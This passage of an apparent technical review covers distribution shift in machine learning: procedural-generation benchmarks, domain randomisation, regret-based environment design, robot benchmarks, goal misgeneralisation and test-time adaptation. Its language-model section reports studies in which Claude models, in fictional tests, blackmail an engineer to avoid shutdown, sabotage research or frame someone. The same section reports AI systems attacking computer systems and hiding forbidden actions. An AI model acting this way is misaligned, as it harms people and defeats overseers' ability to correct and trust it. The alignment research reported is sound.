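With 500 levels, the small network solved 27 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, and a small gap remained even with 16,000. More practice on each level didn't make up for having few levels, just as more cells per patient couldn't replace more patients in Blanchard and colleagues' blood tests. The larger network needed far fewer levels. In a maze game where the policy saw only its immediate surroundings, the larger network with added memory still had a gap of 12 points at 16,000 levels. (CoinRun measures skill at reaching the end of a level. Because the coin is always there, the scores don't show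 whether the policy is pursuing the coin, which matters for a modified version in the next section.)

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to 16 games with a benchmark called Procgen. Policies needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their training and test scores. The standard test uses 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version, and policies overfit in most games. In some games the gap was small but both scores were poor, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

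In another Procgen experiment, policies were trained on a fixed sequence of levels, as in older benchmarks based on Atari games, and became competent at the first several levels of most games. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. A high score on a fixed game can therefore reflect memorised movements.

### Not knowing which environment it is

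In the CoinRun experiments, adding randomness to the policy's actions during training also improved test scores more than standard methods such as dropout did. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They argue that the best policy for the training environments can be the wrong kind of policy for new ones, even when both come from the same distribution.

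One example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that gives the otters' exact location. After enough practice, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. Unless it reads new maps correctly more than 95% of the time, it should look through the windows, even though this was never the best choice in training.

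The map contains all the necessary information, but the robot hasn't learned to read every map. Many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos and disagree about new ones, so the robot is effectively uncertain which of many possible environments it is in. If $\mathcal D$ is the training experience and $M$ is a possible environment, a policy's expected reward at test is

$$\mathbb E_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal D)}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

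where $J_M(\pi)$ is now the policy's reward in $M$. This assumes that the probabilities assigned to the environments before training were right. The policy observes the current state but not $M$, so Ghosh and colleagues call the problem an *epistemic POMDP* (a partially observed Markov decision process whose hidden part reflects a lack of knowledge). The best policy generally needs memory, because the results of its earlier actions are evidence about $M$.

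A guessing game shows how much this can matter. The policy sees an image and keeps guessing its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose the evidence supports three labels for a new image, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Strategy | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 6.0 |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.6 |
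| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.4 |

The policy has learned the correct answers for the training images, so all three strategies can score perfectly there and the training reward doesn't favor any of them. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with photographs of clothing, a standard algorithm learned the first strategy and repeated its wrong guesses. The second row shows why randomness can help a policy without memory. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same general-purpose randomness everywhere can also fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the policy should be.

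Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. It combines them so that any action strongly favoured by one policy remains likely. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP clearly beat a standard algorithm on three and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse than the untrained policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues chose games with large known gaps between training and test performance, so the results don't show how much LEEP would help elsewhere. LEEP has no memory of earlier guesses, so although it can hedge between actions, it can't rule out those that have failed.

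### Domain randomisation

Robots learn slowly in the real world, so developers often train them in simulation, which never matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties during training in the hope that the policy will also work on a real robot. Unlike worst-case training, it usually optimises average performance across the simulations.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used domain randomisation to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. Across the training simulations, they varied the block's size by up to 5%, friction by up to 30% and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%. They also varied gravity, lighting and camera positions, and added delays and random forces. Each simulation kept the same physical properties throughout, so the first few movements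 could show, for example, how heavy the block was, and the policy had a memory so that it could use this information. It achieved a median of 50 successive rotations in simulation, the maximum counted, and 13 on the real hand.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced hand-picked ranges with an automatic procedure:

1. Start with a single simulation, using values measured on the real robot.
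2. Choose one property, set it to the top or bottom of its current range, draw the others at random from theirs, and measure how well the policy does.
3. After enough trials at that end, widen the range if average performance is above an upper threshold, and narrow it if performance is below a lower one.
4. Throughout this process, keep training the policy on simulations drawn from the current ranges.

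The table compares policies on the block task, with up to 50 rotations per trial.

| Ranges used in training | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longer and larger-scale training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the second did five times as well on the real hand. Each real-world figure comes from only ten trials, though the differences are large. The simulated tests used ranges much like the manually chosen ones, so they could not reveal the first policy's weakness. Manually chosen ranges had worked better on the 2018 hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues modified the hand and reran the 2018 policy, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2.

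Their best policy also manipulated a Rubik's cube, following moves from a conventional solving program. Using a cube with built-in sensors, it completed a full 43-step sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of the sequence in six. When cameras tracked the cube's faces instead, it completed no full sequences and reached halfway in two trials.

Further tests support the idea that the policy gathers information during use. In simulation, its first flip of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, and erasing its memory slowed it down again. After a few seconds, a small network could predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then became less common, but performance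 never fully recovered.

### Choosing environments by regret

The automatic procedure widens ranges when the policy succeeds. Another approach is to look for environments where the policy does badly. But an adversary rewarded for the policy's failures can build impossible environments, such as a maze with a walled-off goal, from which the policy learns nothing.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) avoids this by using *regret*, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the policy's own. Since nobody knows the best achievable reward, its algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second policy:

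1. An adversary chooses the settings of an environment.
2. The policy being trained, called the protagonist, tries the environment several times, and so does a second policy, the antagonist.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Training adjusts the adversary to increase this regret and the protagonist to reduce it, while the antagonist learns to earn more reward.

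The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's adversary chooses the maze with the winding corridor, whereas an adversary trained to minimise reward would choose the one with the walled-off goal. As the protagonist learns to solve mazes with winding corridors, its regret on them falls and the adversary has to find new mazes. If some policy comes close to the best achievable reward in every environment, then a policy that exactly minimises the highest regret does too.

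However, the estimate can differ from the true regret. A maze that is solvable but too hard for both policies has an estimated regret of zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building it. The estimate also compares the antagonist's best result with the protagonist's average. If two equally good policies each solve a maze half the time and try it four times, the antagonist almost always succeeds at least once, and the estimated regret averages 0.44. This may be useful, since it directs training towards mazes that the protagonist solves only sometimes, but it also rewards the adversary for environments where success depends on luck.

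The adversary's environments also may not resemble the ones where people will use the policy. *DRED* (data-regularised environment design, 2024) uses a given set of levels to guide the choice of new ones, which helps if the set is representative of the intended environments. A developer without such examples still has to decide what the adversary may vary, just as they would have to choose the ranges in domain randomisation.

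### Robots with moved cameras and altered hardware

Many robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-Plus changes seven aspects of these tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise (*LoopVLA*, 2026). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results on both sets for ABot-M0, a model that had no extra training for the changed tasks.

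| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.8% |
| All 10,030 changed versions | 80.0% |
| Changed lighting | 94.9% |
| Changed background | 94.1% |
| Reworded instructions | 83.9% |
| Moved camera | 65.7% |
| Changed starting position of the robot | 60.8% |

The overall 80% depends on how many versions of each kind the benchmark contains. Someone installing robots in different buildings may be unable to place the camera in exactly the same position each time, so the 66% may be more relevant to them. *RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't establish why the model fails. One plausible explanation is that a new lamp rarely changes the correct movement, whereas a new starting position requires movements that the demonstrations may not include. That would be the problem DAgger addresses, except that here the researcher puts the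 robot in the unfamiliar state.

Other models are weak in similar places. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its own model lost 78.8 percentage points when the camera moved, leaving a success rate of 9.8%. Rewording the instructions affected it much less, because a separate planner interprets them. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) makes the changes progressively more severe. Its results for GR00T-N1.7, another vision-language-action model, include:

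| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise in the gripper's position | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| Distracting objects | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

In the last row, success rises with severity, so a change that a researcher labels severe isn't always harder for the model.

Even the camera results may be too favourable, because many robots have a second camera on the wrist that still provides a familiar view when someone moves the main camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist camera during training and testing, both in simulation and on a real robot with its main camera in a new place. This better measures how well a model handles a new main view, but testing with both cameras is closer to actual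 use for robots that will keep their wrist camera.

These benchmarks mostly change one thing at a time. An unfamiliar home changes the furniture, objects and lighting together, and a robot that handles each change separately may still fail on the combination. A robot that succeeds in a new home with its usual cameras and hardware may also fail when someone moves a camera. Success in new homes and success on these benchmarks are therefore evidence of robustness to different sets of changes.

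*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and set-up. It tested nine models on eleven properties, including the camera's mounting, the table's height, how strongly the motors respond to commands, and errors in the robot's sense of its own position. Some of these changes do not affect the camera images, and training on altered images did not help the models cope with them. The robot hand's developers varied the physics as well as the images in training and gave the policy a memory, so it could detect a changed motor from how the hand moved.

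## Policies that stay capable but pursue a different goal

The robot benchmarks in the previous section report success rates, which don't show what a policy did when it failed. In the game CoinRun, levels normally have a coin at the far right. Suppose two policies play it after someone has moved the coins. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 20% | 20% |
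| Dies or gets stuck | 75% | 5% |
| Misses the coin and reaches the end | 5% | 75% |

Both policies score 20%. Policy A can no longer play the game, while policy B plays it well but runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin. More practice at jumping might help policy A, but it would only make policy B better at reaching the end of the level.

### Two dimensions of robustness

In 2019 Mikulik proposed splitting robustness into two dimensions, how well a policy's capabilities survive a shift and how well its goal does. On this view, greater robustness is not always an improvement, because a policy that keeps its skills but not its goal may do more harm than one that becomes confused. A confused policy mostly causes accidents, whereas a capable policy with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about a bad outcome, and a sufficiently capable one might resist being shut down. Mikulik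 acknowledged that neither dimension had an obvious measure.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. The intended reward is correct in these cases, unlike a badly chosen reward, which a policy can earn in full while doing something nobody wanted.

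One objection is that behaviour doesn't divide uniquely into a goal and an ability. A policy that runs past a coin might be good at reaching the right-hand end of the level, or it might be trying to collect coins but recognise them only when they are next to a wall. If any reward function can count as a goal, no policy is incompetent, because every behaviour is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

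The objection shows that inferring a goal requires assumptions, but developers usually have more evidence than one recording of the policy. They can change the environment and see what the policy pursues, or train it briefly on levels with moved coins. If it soon learns to collect them reliably, poor jumping was probably not the problem. With a language model, they can reword the prompt and see whether the failure disappears.

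Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations for a path $\tau$ that a policy takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the policy pursues some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if the policy follows some fixed rule $d$ without a goal, averaged over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

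They calculated both probabilities in a small grid, where every possible goal was to reach one particular square.

| What the policy does in the new grid | Probability that it is pursuing a goal |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck after its starting position changes | 6.7% |

The test gives clear results here partly because the list of goals is short. The list doesn't include "move exactly like this", so aimless movement can't count as success. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful list is hard to define in general and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

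### CoinRun with the coin moved

In their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained policies on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the end wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. They then tested the policies on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The policies still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

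The success rate alone can hide this result by suggesting partial success. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a policy trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small difference could come from the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see the coin. Their policies hit it more often than this estimate, so some attraction to the coin may have remained.

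In ordinary levels, a policy that had learned to go right would behave the same as one that had learned to go to the wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made it possible to pass through the end wall. The policy went through all 114 times it got there, and kept moving right. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues warn that a policy could similarly learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

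Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find cheese near the upper right corner, it kept using the position as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

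### Conditions for goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for this failure. The training environments must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that transfer, since otherwise it may memorise movements. There must also be a *proxy*, a substitute goal that matches the intended reward in training but diverges from it in the test environments. Ordinary CoinRun levels meet the first condition through their varied layouts, and the coin's fixed position supplies the proxy. Training on more of these levels would therefore improve the policy's skill without giving any evidence about which goal to pursue.

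Even under these conditions, the policy might learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is simpler to learn or provides more frequent feedback. In one of their games, a policy collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it even tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

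Sometimes the training reward is equally consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer cared about colour or shape.

### Training on levels with high regret

In CoinRun, levels that distinguish the coin from the end of the level helped even when they were rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why developers can't rely on rare levels to help. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere gets an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training only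 gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may produce that policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a share $\beta$ of the levels in use are distinguishing ones, and following the proxy can lose more than $C$ in each, then some policy that is acceptable in training loses more than $\beta C$ in use. With $\alpha=1\%$, $\varepsilon=2\%$, $\beta=95\%$ and $C=0.8$, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.76 in use. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

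Their remedy is regret-based environment design, which trains the policy on levels where its regret, the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward, is largest. A policy that always goes to the corner of a maze has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects levels with the cheese elsewhere. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels. In the example, the loss in deployment would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.76. But getting within 2% of the best reward on the worst level is much harder than doing so on average.

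Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the methods in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In two of the games, policies trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. They tested two regret-based methods:

- *Prioritised level replay* samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice.
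- *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small random edits to the levels it uses and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high.

In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. When ACCEL had the exact best reward for each level, it learned the right goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. A more practical version estimates the best reward as the highest the policy has earned on that level. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the policy rarely earned a high reward there by chance, and the estimated regret was much too low.

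These methods can't select a kind of level that never appears. When the training distribution had no levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Developers can use these methods without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need a simulator that can produce levels where the proxy fails, and a reward that is still correct in those levels. A reward designed for ordinary situations may be wrong there.

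### How alignment training carries over in language models

Language models can also keep their abilities in situations where their training in good behaviour doesn't carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an autonomous agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action after training on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

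| Extra training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data consist of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, has to decide what to do. Training on them matched the best result from test-like data with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment on such audits, so a developer who relied on the original test would have overestimated the improvement.

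Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice data teach ethical reasoning as well as correct actions. The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the advice conversations did little, and the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The two kinds of data also came from different procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using unfamiliar situations.

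The original failure probably had a different cause from the CoinRun failure, where the reward reinforced running to the end. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think the model treated the test prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

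More varied training helped here too. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the safety-training chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

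Training against specific tests can improve behaviour on other tests too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once, and their strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in longer audits. Using several benchmarks may have made narrow solutions less likely to succeed, and each method targeted one well-defined problem rather than good behaviour in general.

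Anthropic's experience since May has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training frequently generalises badly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over to some new situations but cautioned that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

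Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was computing when it acted. Langosco and colleagues, for example, learned more about their CoinRun system by examining its critic. A model's written reasoning may become less useful for this purpose. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes methods for inspecting a model's internal activity more urgent.

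## Adapting, detecting shift and abstaining at test time

When the test distribution is unknown during training, the first data from it are the inputs the model receives in use. For example, a new hospital's scans arrive without diagnoses, but a developer can compare them with the training images and use the differences to update the model or to decide which scans to leave to a doctor. As in domain adaptation before deployment, the inputs alone don't determine how labels relate to them in the new distribution, so every method here needs a further assumption.

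### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a finished classifier by making its predictions on test inputs more confident. They measure confidence by entropy. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction is 0.69 if it is split 50–50, 0.33 if it is split 90–10 and 0 if it is certain. Confident predictions are right more often on average, and corrupting an image tends to raise the entropy, so low entropy is a rough substitute for low error.

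Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a number $\gamma$ and add a number $\beta$. For each batch of test inputs, Tent takes four steps:

1. Replace the means and standard deviations from training with those of the current batch.
2. Predict the labels and calculate the average entropy.
3. Adjust every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
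4. Use the adjusted values for the next batch.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to ImageNet's test photographs. Tent's error on it was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for step 1 alone. On a similar set of small images, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Step 1 alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain there came from the new means and standard deviations.

Tent brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, whose images look much like those in the original ImageNet. On a more difficult shift, where a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

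### Errors that reinforce themselves

If a model gives a photograph of a cow a 60% chance of showing a camel, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to raise that probability. In the cows and camels example, a model that relies on the background is already confident and is wrong 90% of the time at test, so Tent would tend to strengthen its mistakes. Minimising entropy also doesn't rule out a useless model, because one that gives every input the same label with complete confidence has zero entropy.

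In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Tent on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation had an accuracy of 18.0% without adaptation. Tent reduced this to 2.1% when the images arrived one class after another, and to 0.1% when they arrived one at a time, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Tent normalises using the mean and standard deviation of each test batch, which are poorly estimated from a single image and biased when the batch contains only one class.

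Group normalisation avoids this problem by calculating its statistics within each image. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. SAR² is Niu and colleagues' repaired method.

| Test conditions | No adaptation | Tent | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images one at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 53.8% |
| Images in class order | 30.6% | 22.0% | 51.7% |
| Fifteen corruptions mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 43.3% |

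Tent still did harm because the network often ended up assigning every image to the same class. The gradients that drive the updates grew sharply just before this happened. SAR² therefore skips very uncertain inputs, which tend to produce large gradients, and looks for parameter values where small changes barely affect the entropy. It also penalises features that duplicate one another and general bias towards particular classes.

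Tent was safer on milder shifts. Under mixed corruptions, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at medium severity but lowered it from 29.9% to 16.5% at the highest severity. A developer without labels may not know which case applies.

### Training on a second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, adapt with a task that supplies its own answers. Software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to say by how much. The method works as follows:

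1. During training, give the network shared early layers and two branches, one that classifies objects and one that predicts rotations. Train both tasks together.
2. When a test image arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies, and rotate them.
3. Adjust the shared layers to predict these rotations better.
4. Classify the original image with the adjusted layers and the unchanged object branch.
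5. Restore the old parameters before the next image, or keep the new ones if the images come from the same or a slowly changing distribution.

Adapting with the rotation task works on a single image, and a network can't succeed at the task by giving the same answer every time. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the error fell from 17.4% to 15.9%, whereas Tent brought no improvement. Training on both tasks without adapting at test time gave an error of 16.7%, so adaptation provided about half the gain.

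The second task, predicting how an image has been rotated, has to be informative about the first, classification. On video frames, adaptation raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Black margins in many of the aeroplane images revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up. For convex losses, Sun and colleagues prove that a small step on the rotation task also lowers the classification loss if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. Across 75 corrupted test sets, the agreement between the gradients correlated at 0.93 with the improvement. But calculating the classification gradient requires the true label, so a developer can't check this condition once the model is in use.

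### Learning in advance how to adapt

Tent and rotation prediction rely on the developer's guess about what kind of update will help. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, instead learn how to adapt from training data that come in groups, such as the handwriting of different people. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose a group and draw $K$ labelled examples from it.
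2. Let an adaptation procedure $h$, with parameters $\phi$, see only the inputs and turn the model's parameters $\theta$ into new ones, $\theta'$.
3. Predict the labels with $\theta'$ and measure the loss.
4. Change both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce that loss.

The objective is therefore the loss after adaptation:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

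where $g$ is the classifier. At test time, the developer runs step 2 on a batch from the new group and then predicts.

In one example, a handwritten character could be a "2" or an "a". An ordinary model wrongly answered "2". The adaptive model made the same mistake after seeing two of the writer's characters, but correctly answered "a" after seeing 50, which included clearer examples of both. On 35 new writers, ordinary training gave 80.1% accuracy on average and 62.9% on the worst writer. The simplest adaptive version reached 85.7% on average and 72.6% on the worst writer. Like Tent's first step, it recalculates the normalisation statistics for each batch, but it also fills every training batch from a single group, so the model learns to use those statistics. Without that training, the same recalculation gave 81.1% on average and 66.9% on the worst writer.

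When test inputs arrived one at a time, adaptive models came close to their full accuracy within 10 rotated digits or 25 corrupted photographs. The method still needs grouped training data, and the way a group's inputs relate to its labels must carry over to new groups. In the cows and camels example, a model could learn to reverse its rule when the two clues, shape and background, usually disagree, but this would fail in a country where the shape had become unreliable instead of the background.

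*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) extends learned adaptation by training a second network to predict several possible weight updates directly.

### Language models that learn while reading

A language model can train on any text it reads, because each next word is a label. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested this by having the model take one gradient step on each stretch of 128 tokens after predicting it, changing some matrices in the last quarter of its layers. On books, this lowered the prediction loss of models with standard attention by 5–8%. The loss fell by less than 1% in hybrid models, probably because most of their attention layers already keep a memory that changes as the model reads.

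One standard model had a loss of 3.09 with either 2,000 or 32,000 tokens of context. With 2,000 tokens and parameter updates at test time, its loss was 2.92. But the updates didn't store what the text said. Cutting off earlier text lowered the unadapted models' scores on eight benchmarks by 6 to 50 points, and training on the full document first recovered none of those points. Saka concludes that the models had adapted to style and vocabulary. Forcing facts into the parameters in the same way gave 30% recall, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt, and lowered scores on a test of school mathematics by 36 to 38 points.

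Better update rules may help more. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates a model by training it to predict its own next internal state, and reports gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points for four models on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also replaces a generic objective with one designed for next-word prediction. The size of the update matters too. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) shows theoretically when a fixed number of update steps fails under shift, and proposes choosing the number based on the prompt.

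Some prompts include solved examples, which are labelled data from the new task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) uses such examples to train a small add-on to the model for each task. Sharing one add-on between tasks hurt performance on a set of visual puzzles but helped on another benchmark. Without solved examples, a model may have to learn from its own answers. One method described in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. If 60% of the model's attempts make the same mistake, the method rewards that mistake, much as Tent strengthens a confident error.

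### Choosing when not to answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it abstain. The software gives each input a score for how uncertain the model is or how unusual the input looks, and passes the input to a person if the score crosses a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the model answers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and makes 100 mistakes:

| Model's confidence | Scans | Mistakes | Error rate |
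|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 80–95% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 63 | 42% |

Answering every scan gives 100% coverage and a 10% error rate. A threshold of 80% gives 85% coverage and a 4.4% error rate (37 of 850), and a threshold of 95% gives 60% coverage and a 2% error rate. If doctors make no mistakes on the scans they receive, sending them the scans that fall between the two thresholds is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than ten times as much as a doctor's reading.

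These error rates come from labelled scans. At another hospital, the most confident group might have an error rate of 20% instead of 2%, and the threshold alone would not detect the change.

Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from predicting errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans come from a new machine, and the model misreads 10 of these and 90 of the other 900. If the model used a perfect detector of unusual scans to abstain on all 100, its error rate on the rest would still be 10%. Unusual inputs can be easy to classify, and the model can make errors on familiar inputs that are ambiguous. A detector that uses only the inputs also can't detect a change in the labels alone.

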